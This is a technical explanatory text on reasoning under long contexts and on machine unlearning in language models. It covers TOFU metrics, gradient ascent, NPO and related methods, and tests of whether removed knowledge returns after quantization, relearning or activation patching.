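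The second experiment uses plain text. Golikov and colleagues asked each model to solve several unrelated AIME problems in a single answer, and scored only the last one. Accuracy stayed high for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and all five open-weight models, which range from 7 to 120 billion parameters.

The open-weight models had between 65,536 and 128,000 tokens for these answers. If a model ran out, Golikov and colleagues counted the last problem as solved, because the model might still have been working on it. This is generous, since the model might equally have been stuck on an earlier problem, but it means the token limit can't have caused the drop directly.

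They blame what they call attention dilution. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If token *i* has a relevance score *sᵢ*, its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the one token that matters has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. It gets about 13% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. The working for earlier problems could therefore take weight away from the problem the model is trying to solve.

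A model could avoid this dilution, though, by learning to give relevant tokens higher scores in longer texts. In the example, a score of 7.3 instead of 5 would restore the 13%. Golikov and colleagues describe the drop as a fundamental limit of standard attention and call for models that clear out old working during a chain of thought. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are evidence against a limit that applies to every model, unless those two already use such a method. Their developers have not published enough detail to tell whether they do.

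The drop has other possible explanations. A model might reason less about each problem when it has several to solve. Comparing the number of tokens it uses on the last problem with the number it uses on the same problem alone would show whether this happens. The model may also have had little training on prompts with several problems. If further training on such prompts removed the drop without any change to the model's design, the design was not the obstacle.

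The earlier working might also interfere through its content rather than its length. In NoisyBench, distractors did more harm when they resembled the question, and AIME solutions look much alike. An experimenter could test this by replacing the earlier working with the same amount of text about cookery. If accuracy recovers, similarity matters more than length. Measuring the attention weights alone would not establish the cause, because weights on individual tokens tend to shrink in any longer text, including text the model handles well. The experimenter would also have to raise the weights on the last problem artificially and see whether the model then solved it.

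Golikov and colleagues meant this experiment to help separate decoding failures from reasoning failures. None of its problems were scrambled, so it can't explain the low scores on scrambled text. But it suggests one way decoding could make a model worse at the mathematics, because a model that writes thousands of tokens to unscramble a problem then has to solve it with all that text still in its context.

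## TOFU: removing chosen knowledge without damaging the rest

A model can be untrustworthy because of what it has learned, even when its input is clean and familiar. It may have memorised someone's social security number, the text of a copyrighted novel, or advice that would help a person make a biological weapon. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives all three as reasons for removing knowledge from a trained model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act also give people a right to request deletion of their personal data.

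The surest way to remove knowledge is to delete the relevant data and retrain the model from scratch. Repeating pretraining for every request would take too much compute, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. Researchers still judge these methods against the retrained model as the ideal. The forget set is the data whose influence a method should remove, and the retain set is the data on which performance should stay the same. Safe unlearning removes the chosen knowledge and preserves the model's other abilities. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" leaks nothing, but it doesn't meet this definition because it no longer answers the questions it should.

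### Two hundred authors who don't exist

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made it practical to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 imaginary authors. In a first attempt, it gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". The researchers then specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other details themselves, which made the biographies much more varied.

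The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions. This raised Llama's ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10% of the data. As the ideal for comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on only the remaining authors. Training this "retain model" takes five passes through fewer than 4,000 questions and requires no new pretraining.

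Invented authors allow a controlled test because the experimenters know exactly where the model learned each fact. A real novelist may appear on thousands of web pages, and nobody could be sure of finding them all.

This design also makes the task simpler than a real deletion request. The model learned these facts in a short, separate stage at the end of its training, whereas a real person's details would have been mixed with everything else in its pretraining data. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) therefore also tests its method on Zephyr-7B, whose developers never fine-tuned it on the data in question. TOFU also supplies the exact forget and retain sets. A company that receives a deletion request has to find the relevant text itself and may no longer have it, a problem that *Confess What You Know* (2026) studies. Finally, TOFU requires the model to forget everything about an author, while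 a real person might want it to forget only an old address.

### Truth ratio, forget quality and model utility

One of the questions asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. A model could stop giving that answer and still consider it much likelier than any other. To detect this, Maini and colleagues compare the probability of a paraphrase of the right answer, *ã*, with the average probability of several wrong answers in a similar form, *âᵢ*, such as "romance". With five wrong answers, the truth ratio is

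$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where *q* is the question and |*a*| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of the exact original wording.

Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.15 on average, so the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25. The retain model, whose training data never mentioned Montenegro, gives them 0.30 and 0.27, a ratio of 0.9. An unlearned model that gives 0.10 and 0.09 has the same ratio as the retain model. One that gives 0.02 and 0.08 has a ratio of 4, so it avoids the right answer, which also distinguishes it from a model that was never trained on it.

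Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain model over the whole forget set. If *F*(*r*) is the share of questions with a ratio of at most *r*, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two models:

$$D = \max_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retain}}(r) \right|$$

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test didn't detect a difference between the models, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as success.

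However, a p-value also depends on the number of questions, so the same gap gives very different scores on TOFU's three forget sets.

| Forget set | Questions | Forget quality when *D* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 |

With 40 questions, even a gap of 0.3 narrowly passes the test. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 on the 1% set, but that still corresponds to a gap of about 0.1. Forgetting 20 authors looks so much harder than forgetting two partly because the test is stricter with more questions.

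Model utility measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should retain. It is the harmonic mean of nine results, which come from calculating three scores (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L recall and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. As in NoisyBench, one very low score pulls the whole average down, so severe damage to a single ability shows up in the total.

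Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, and none reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% set. On the larger sets, the methods that forgot more also made the models useless. One unlearned Llama model answered a question about an author's plans with "behind running running running". The damage was greatest on questions most similar to the forgotten material. In one run on the 5% set, ROUGE-L recall fell sharply for the retained authors, fell less for real authors, and hardly changed for general facts.

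### Why gradient ascent damages a model

The simplest of the four methods, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. It changes the model's weights to lower the log-probability of each token in the answers that the model should forget. For a token with probability *p*, calculus gives

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

A token at probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one at 0.01 gets a weight of 100, so the method seems to push hardest on what the model has already forgotten. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the damage mainly to this weight. In one of the paper's runs, the weight exceeded 10¹⁷ after about 30 steps.

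The weight exaggerates the push, though, because ∇*p* shrinks along with *p*. A language model gives each possible token a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that produces attention weights. For the token's own score,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

The push on the score is 0.50 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.99 when *p* is 0.01, so it is about twice as strong, not 50 times. The main problem is that the push does not weaken as *p* falls. Zhang and colleagues point out that each step can keep moving the model by a roughly constant amount, and that the method has no natural end because log *p* has no lowest value. They prove, for a much simpler model (a logistic classifier with nearly unrelated examples), that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

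The same weights also produce all the model's other answers. The answer about Montenegro contains the phrase "writes in the genre of", and gradient ascent lowers the probability of those ordinary words along with that of "Historical Fiction". Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. Forget quality rises briefly and then drops, and model utility soon reaches zero.

### Weights that shrink as the model forgets

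One remedy, which Wang and colleagues call weighted gradient ascent (WGA), is to multiply each token's term by a power of its own probability, *p*^α. If the training program treats this factor as a constant, the weight changes from 1/*p* to *p*^(α−1), so setting α = 1 cancels the 1/*p* exactly.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is a version of DPO with only rejected answers, here the ones that the model should forget. With *q* now standing for the answer's probability before unlearning and *b* for a setting that the user chooses, it minimises

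$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\,\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{b}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set. Unlike log *p*, this loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2p^b}{p^b + q^b}$$

At the start, *p* = *q*, so the weight is 1. With *b* = 1, the weight is 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, when *p* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. As *b* approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The table shows the push on the score of a one-token answer whose *p* started at 0.5.

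| Current probability | Gradient ascent | WGA, α = 1 | NPO, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the distance that NPO moves the model grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Most answers have more than one token, and NPO applies a single weight to the whole answer. If every token in a 30-token answer becomes 10% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls to about 4% of its original value, and with *b* = 1 the weight falls to 0.08. Unlearning can therefore slow while each token is still quite likely. A smaller *b* delays this. Wang and colleagues instead calculate a separate weight for each token, which they call token-wise NPO (TNPO).

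On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that only methods based on NPO exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5% set. On the 10% set, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set exceeded 0.05 while largely preserving utility. The added training also improved forget quality, up to a point. They suspect that it preserves the form of the answers, so the unlearned model gives fluent wrong answers, as the retain model does.

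### The G-effect

Scores taken at the end of unlearning don't show when or where the damage happened. Wang and colleagues' G-effect ("gradient effect") measures it at each step. Let 𝓛 be the objective that a method minimises and 𝓡 the risk, a measure of how badly the model predicts some set of data. Plain gradient descent with a small step size η changes the risk by approximately

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta - \eta \nabla\mathcal{L}) - \mathcal{R}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, e, \qquad e = \nabla\mathcal{R}^{\top} \nabla\mathcal{L}$$

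where θ stands for the model's weights and *e* is the G-effect. A negative G-effect raises the risk and makes the model worse on that data. On the forget set it should therefore be strongly negative, and on all other data it should be zero or positive.

Forgetting chosen data and preserving the rest can conflict even in a model with two weights. Suppose the gradient of the risk is (3, 1) on the forget set and (1, 1) on the retain set. Gradient ascent has the objective gradient (−3, −1), so its G-effect is −10 on the forget set and −4 on the retain set. An objective with the gradient (−2, 2) would have G-effects of −4 and 0. It forgets more slowly but, for a small enough step, does almost no harm to performance on the retain set. Gradient ascent always follows the forget set's gradient, so it does more damage the more closely the retained data resemble the forgotten data. This fits the order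 in which Maini and colleagues' scores fell.

Wang and colleagues tracked the G-effect on the 5% set with Llama-2-7B. Under gradient ascent, it fell to about −350,000 on the forget set and followed a similar path on the retained data, with the worst damage between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, gradient ascent could remove more than it damaged, so stopping early helps. The damage was greatest in the layers nearest the input. NPO had much smaller effects on both the forget set and the retained data, and it tended to give more weight to examples whose removal did little harm. But it also gave small weights to some examples that the model could have forgotten with almost no harm to the retained data.

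The retaining G-effect stayed negative overall for every objective they tried, so for the final comparison they added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. The table includes their measure of extraction strength, which is high when a model needs little help to reproduce an answer exactly. The table gives forget quality as a logarithm, apparently the natural one, so 0.05 becomes about −3.

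| Method (5% set, Llama-2-7B) | Extraction, forgotten authors | Extraction, retained authors | Model utility | Log of forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −12.4 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 | −28.8 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 | −10.0 |
| WGA | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 | −16.3 |
| TNPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −32.1 |

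Measured by extraction strength, WGA and TNPO best balance removing the chosen knowledge with keeping the rest, but both damage what the model knows about the other authors. With WGA, the score on retained authors dropped from 0.83 to 0.47, while model utility rose slightly. Model utility can miss this kind of loss because it also covers real authors and general facts, and gives credit for reworded answers. Training the model to say "I don't know" taught it that reply but didn't remove the original answer.

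None of the methods comes near −3. The TNPO model is as easy to tell from the retain model as the original was, even though it can hardly reproduce a forgotten answer. It has probably gone too far, like the invented model with a truth ratio of 4. Wang and colleagues aim to erase as much as possible, whereas forget quality is highest when a model behaves as if it had never seen the data. Their goal seems better for instructions on making a weapon. It is less clearly better for information about a private person, because if a model conspicuously avoids the truth about someone, users can infer that it was trained on that information.

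NPO's forget quality here, about 0.00005, also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result on the same set. They trained for ten passes instead of five and plotted each method at its best point in training, so at least some of the difference comes from when training stopped.

### Results from 2026

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) introduces MASC, an unlearning method with a built-in stopping rule. MASC compares the model's score for each token in an answer to be forgotten with its scores for the leading alternatives, and stops lowering the token's score once it no longer dominates them. Training ends when few dominant tokens remain in a small sample of the forget set. The table shows results on the 10% forget set with Llama-2-7B.

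| Model | ROUGE-L, forgotten authors | Probability of forgotten answer | Model utility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.63 | – |
| Retain model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.61 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 307 s |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 907 s |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 856 s |
| SimNPO (a form of NPO that adjusts for length) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 542 s |
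| MASC | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 88 s |

MASC is by far the fastest method and keeps the most utility, but it is less clearly the best at forgetting. Its ROUGE-L score varied widely between runs, and the probability it assigns to the forgotten answers is still more than twice the retain model's. Its model utility is higher than the original model's, which removing knowledge can't explain. Di Gennaro and colleagues also ran MASC and SimNPO on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Larger models kept more utility, and about the same amount of the material they were meant to forget remained at every size.

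The retain model has a ROUGE-L score of 0.40 even though it was never trained on these authors, because an answer usually repeats words from the question, so even a wrong guess overlaps with the reference. A score far below 0.40 is a sign of nonsense, as *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* noted about earlier methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) nevertheless counts a large reduction in this score as a success, along with higher forget quality.

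Other recent results are hard to compare with these. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests seven methods on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, and finds that only one, UNLEARN, exceeds a forget quality of 0.1 while keeping utility close to the original model's. *TULIP* (2026) also reports "model utility", but calculates it as an average of ROUGE-L scores, which could hide a severe drop in one ability that the harmonic mean would reveal. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) makes the test more realistic by sending deletion requests one after another. It measures forget quality over all the requests at the end, so a method scores lower if knowledge of an earlier author returns.

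Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, update only the layers where the forget set's gradient is large relative to the retain set's. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, this left less memorised text than ordinary gradient ascent with training on retained data (2.96 against 4.24 on their own ten-point scale) and preserved more utility (2.42 against 2.07). Another method, SURE, removed more memorised text but preserved less utility. The paper doesn't use TOFU's standard scores in this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the others. It also tests whether compressing the model brings the knowledge back, a risk the next section covers.

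### Unlearning a link between object and background

Researchers can also use unlearning against spurious features. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, the August 2026 study that showed models the usual background without the object, tries to make them forget the link between the two. A deletion request names the data, but here the researchers have to construct a forget set that contains the link and little else. They do this in three ways:

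- PURGE-D cuts each picture in two. The object alone goes into the retain set and the background alone into the forget set.
- PURGE-H asks the model whether the object is present, in original pictures and in copies from which a program has erased it. Correct answers go into the retain set and mistakes into the forget set.
- PURGE-M uses a language model to suggest things that often accompany the object and a detector to find them. Pictures with the object but few such cues go into the retain set, and those with the cues but no object into the forget set.

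They then train the model with gradient ascent, gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing its predictions on retained pictures, or NPO. PURGE-M with NPO generally did best. The table shows its accuracy on the researchers' own test pictures, which they divided into four groups by whether the object and the cues were present.

| Model | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% → 77.5% | 32.0% → 60.1% |
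| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% → 82.9% | 46.3% → 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% → 77.2% | 47.5% → 59.2% |

The method also worked on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds. It raised the worst-group accuracy of a CLIP model from 44.9% to 79.6% without reducing its average accuracy of about 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data raised worst-group accuracy nearly as much, to 77.1%, but reduced average accuracy to 81.3%.

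The larger models are mainly compared with their unmodified versions, which makes the cause of their gains harder to identify. When a question has only two answers, making a false "yes" less likely is nearly the same as training the model to say "no". Results on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, suggest that much of the gain came from something other than forgetting. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 98.1%, but about two thirds of that increase came from objects the model had previously missed. The retain set, which contains pictures of objects with the answer "yes", could have taught it to find them.

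On 2,400 questions from MM-SpuBench, a test of spurious cues, LLaVA corrected 464 of its earlier errors and made only 18 new ones. The paper gives LLaVA's final accuracy on this benchmark as 71.9% in one place and 78.3% in another, so the exact gain is uncertain. All the benchmarks test for hallucination or spurious cues, so a model that had become worse at reading charts or road signs could still do well on them, whereas TOFU at least includes questions about general facts.

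## Whether removed knowledge stays removed: tests by compression, retraining and inspection

A model may stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the information. It might refuse to give a private person's address, continue a passage of a copyrighted novel in different words, or name the wrong genre for one of TOFU's invented authors, then produce the correct address, wording and genre after a small change to its weights. The same could be true of a model whose developer claims it has lost hazardous knowledge. Scores taken straight after unlearning can't show whether the information is gone, so researchers also compress the model, retrain it briefly, inspect its internal calculations, or ask about the removed fact indirectly.

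### Rounding the change away

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1 and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. A change from 0.54 to 0.56 would survive, because 0.56 rounds to 0.6. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.02 survives in about one weight in five.

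The size of the step depends on the number of bits *N* and the largest weight in the group:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. A change of 1 survives in 4% of the weights with 4 bits and in 64% with 8 bits.

Unlearning methods usually make deliberately small changes to the model because large ones damage its other abilities. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that the MUSE benchmark uses a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate used to train Llama 3 8B. They cite one earlier study of how compression and unlearning interact, but they tested the effect more extensively and offered rounding as the explanation.

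They used MUSE's two collections, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They unlearned each with gradient ascent or NPO, either alone or with one of two safeguards: further training on retained text, or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the novels' actual text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
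|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, no safeguard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with the penalty behaves almost identically to the retrained model. At 4 bits, it again reproduces most of the text, while the retrained model does not, so compression isn't simply making every model better at guessing the novels. Two more advanced 4-bit methods gave similar results on the news articles. With gradient ascent without a safeguard, the text stayed removed after compression only because the method had destroyed the model, which also scored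 zero on questions about material it was meant to keep.

Across both collections, the methods with a safeguard kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% with 4 bits. The 83% seems to be measured against the compressed original model. For example, the reported recovery of about 89% for gradient ascent with the penalty on the novels is its score of 75.6 divided by the compressed original's 85.3. Measured against the uncompressed original, the published scores for memorised text and factual questions give an average of roughly 62%, which is still far above 21%. The 83% figure is fair for someone choosing between two compressed models, but the 62% figure is a better estimate of how much of the original knowledge returned.

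Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. With SURE, compression changed the score of gradient ascent with the penalty only from 16.6 to 16.4. But the larger changes can damage the model. When Zhang and colleagues combined SURE with gradient ascent and training on retained text, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

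### Relearning and the model that never knew

A tester can also train the unlearned model briefly on the removed material and see how fast it improves. Improvement alone doesn't show that the model kept the knowledge, because any working model learns something from training. For comparison, the tester gives the same training to a retain model, which never saw the material. The figures below are invented.

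| | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Unlearned model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The retain model gained 0.20 from learning these facts for the first time. The unlearned model gained 0.50 from the same training, and the extra 0.30 suggests that it still held part of the information. Without the retain model for comparison, we couldn't tell how much of the 0.50 came from new learning.

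Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) include this test in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared toolkit for unlearning research. They train each model for one pass through the 400 questions of TOFU's 10% forget set and divide the retain model's gain by the unlearned model's, which gives 0.4 in the example. They cap the result at 1, so a model that relearns more slowly than the retain model gets the top score. Slow relearning can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model, so they exclude models that lost more than 20% of their utility.

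### Probes and activation patching

Inspection looks for the information inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the hidden state *h*:

$$P(\text{fact is true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The tester fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* on examples with known answers and leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, the tester could train a probe on the retained authors to tell those born in Asia from the rest, then apply it to the forgotten ones. If it succeeds, the hidden states may still contain the birthplace, but the probe might instead be relying on the author's name, so this test also needs a retain model for comparison. Even a successful probe shows only that the information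 is present, not that the model could use it to answer.

Dorna and colleagues tried something similar by training a new output layer and attaching it to the eleventh of a small Llama model's 16 layers. The models scored so poorly with this output layer that the researchers learned little from the results and left them out of their ranking.

Activation patching tests whether a working model can use the information. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, build their Unlearning Depth Score on it. (This team did not create NoisyBench.) The procedure involves the original model, the unlearned model and a retain model:

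1. All three models process the same question and answer, and the original's probability for each token of the key fact is recorded.
2. At one layer, the tester replaces the original's hidden states with the retain model's, at the positions where the original predicts the key fact. The original then completes its calculation. The tester measures how far the log-probability of the fact drops.
3. The tester repeats this with hidden states from the unlearned model.
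4. The tester does the same at every other layer.

If the unlearned model's states still contain the fact, the original can go on predicting it and the drop is small. The retain model shows how large the drop should be if the fact is missing. With *d* for the drop at layer *l*, the score for one question is

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \min\left(\max(d_l^{\text{unlearned}},\, 0),\ d_l^{\text{retain}}\right)}{\sum_l d_l^{\text{retain}}}$$

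summed over the layers where the retain model's drop exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain model. As a check, the researchers scored a model trained without half of the forget set, and it got 0.50.

In one example, the fact was the genre "historical fiction", and the unlearning method had trained the model to be more likely to answer "I don't know". At layer 13, the drop was 1.30 with the retain model's states but only 0.30 with the unlearned model's, so 23% of the knowledge at that layer was gone. The depth score for the whole question was 0.21. A simpler method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to earlier layers, gave 0.80. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had changed the form of the hidden states so that the output step could no longer decode them, but the original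 model's remaining layers could.

In another model trained to say "I don't know", the average depth was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other kind, including names and book titles. The training changed the model's replies but little of the knowledge behind them.

### Which measures of forgetting can be trusted?

These tests can also check the scores that researchers use to declare a model unlearned. According to Dorna and colleagues, a good measure should be faithful, meaning that it distinguishes models that have the knowledge from models that don't, and robust, meaning that its result still holds after compression or relearning.

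The faithfulness test compares 30 models trained on TOFU's forgotten facts, including paraphrases and biographies, with 30 models trained without those facts. Faithfulness is the probability that a measure correctly ranks two models, one picked at random from each group, so guessing gives 0.5.

For robustness to compression, their printed formula divides the score after compression by the score before it and caps the result at 1:

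$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}},\ 1\right)$$

A score that falls from 0.90 to 0.45 gives *Q* = 0.5. This makes sense if *m* measures forgetting, since half of the apparent forgetting has vanished. But most of their scores measure knowledge, so a rise is the bad outcome. A rise from 0.45 to 0.90 would give 2, which the cap reduces to 1, a perfect score. Their description and plots treat a rise as the failure, so the printed fraction is probably inverted. Lee and colleagues swap the numerator and denominator, which gives 0.5 for the rise.

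Lee and colleagues also object that either version ignores changes in one direction. Compression can make a model's writing worse and so lower its score without removing any knowledge. Their own version penalises both directions:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}|}{|m_{\text{after}}| + |m_{\text{before}}|}$$

This gives 0.67 whether the value falls from 0.90 to 0.45 or rises from 0.45 to 0.90. They compare the unlearned model's gain from relearning with the retain model's in the same way.

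They then compared 20 measures on 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, made with eight methods. The table shows nine of the measures.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
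| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Sensitivity of predictions to weights (Fisher) | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| ROUGE with paraphrased answers | 0.832 | 0.951 | 0.064 | 0.209 |
| Similarity of hidden states (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

Membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training data from how confidently the model predicts it. CKA, which compares the general arrangement of two models' hidden states, did worst overall. Unlearning can change that arrangement without removing any facts. The ROUGE scores failed mainly on relearning, because models that seemed to have forgotten regained their answers much faster than the retain model learned them. The truth ratio, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, was second best at telling the two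 groups of models apart but also did badly on relearning. Extraction strength, which needs only the model's predictions, came third, although it had come first among Dorna and colleagues' 12 measures.

The result calls for some caution, partly because the winning measure is the researchers' own. They compared the 20 measures only on TOFU and on one small model, although they also checked the depth score on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also tested each measure's robustness only on models that counted as unlearned by that measure, so the robustness scores come from different sets of models.

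Lee and colleagues' compression test was probably also easier than Dorna and colleagues'. Dorna and colleagues used only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where rounding restores the most knowledge, and the membership-inference measure scored 0.48. The same measure scored 0.92 in the test by Lee and colleagues, who included higher rates and used the gentler formula. Their suggestion that a good depth score could replace compression and relearning tests therefore seems premature.

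The depth score is still informative about the methods. Lee and colleagues found that a score of 0.77 best separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. At the settings that looked best by the usual measures, only two of the eight methods scored above 0.77, and NPO scored 0.62. When they also used depth to choose settings, NPO's best learning rate rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and its depth score rose to about 0.82. This fits the rounding explanation, since a higher learning rate makes larger changes to the weights, and larger changes are harder to undo.

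A developer without a retain model can skip the second step of the procedure and average the drops caused by the unlearned model's states. This average ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, but a single result has no clear meaning without the retain model.

The ranking of measures may not hold for other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 measures on models that take in both images and text. BLEU, which like ROUGE counts overlapping words, was the most reliable overall. The statistical test behind TOFU's forget quality was the most faithful but less robust, as the truth ratio was for text-only models.

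### Reaching a removed fact in several steps

A model that can't state a person's nationality may still name the continent of their country. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, test for this with questions that depend on a removed fact without mentioning it. To test the fact that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. To answer, the model has to recall that he was a citizen of France and then connect France to Europe.

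The questions use six patterns of reasoning. Answering one may require chaining two facts, applying a general rule to a case, recognizing someone by another name, finding what several facts have in common, ruling out the alternatives, or reasoning backwards from a false consequence. GPT-4o wrote the questions from facts in Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and other language models checked that each had one clear answer and required the intended steps.

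Their score is the share of its earlier accuracy that the model lost:

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

The table reports forget quality for Llama-3.1-8B as a percentage, which is unrelated to the p-value that TOFU calls by the same name. The task vector method subtracts the weight changes that training on the material produced. RMU pushes the model's hidden states for the material towards random values, and attention shifting makes the model attend less to the material's important words.

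| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

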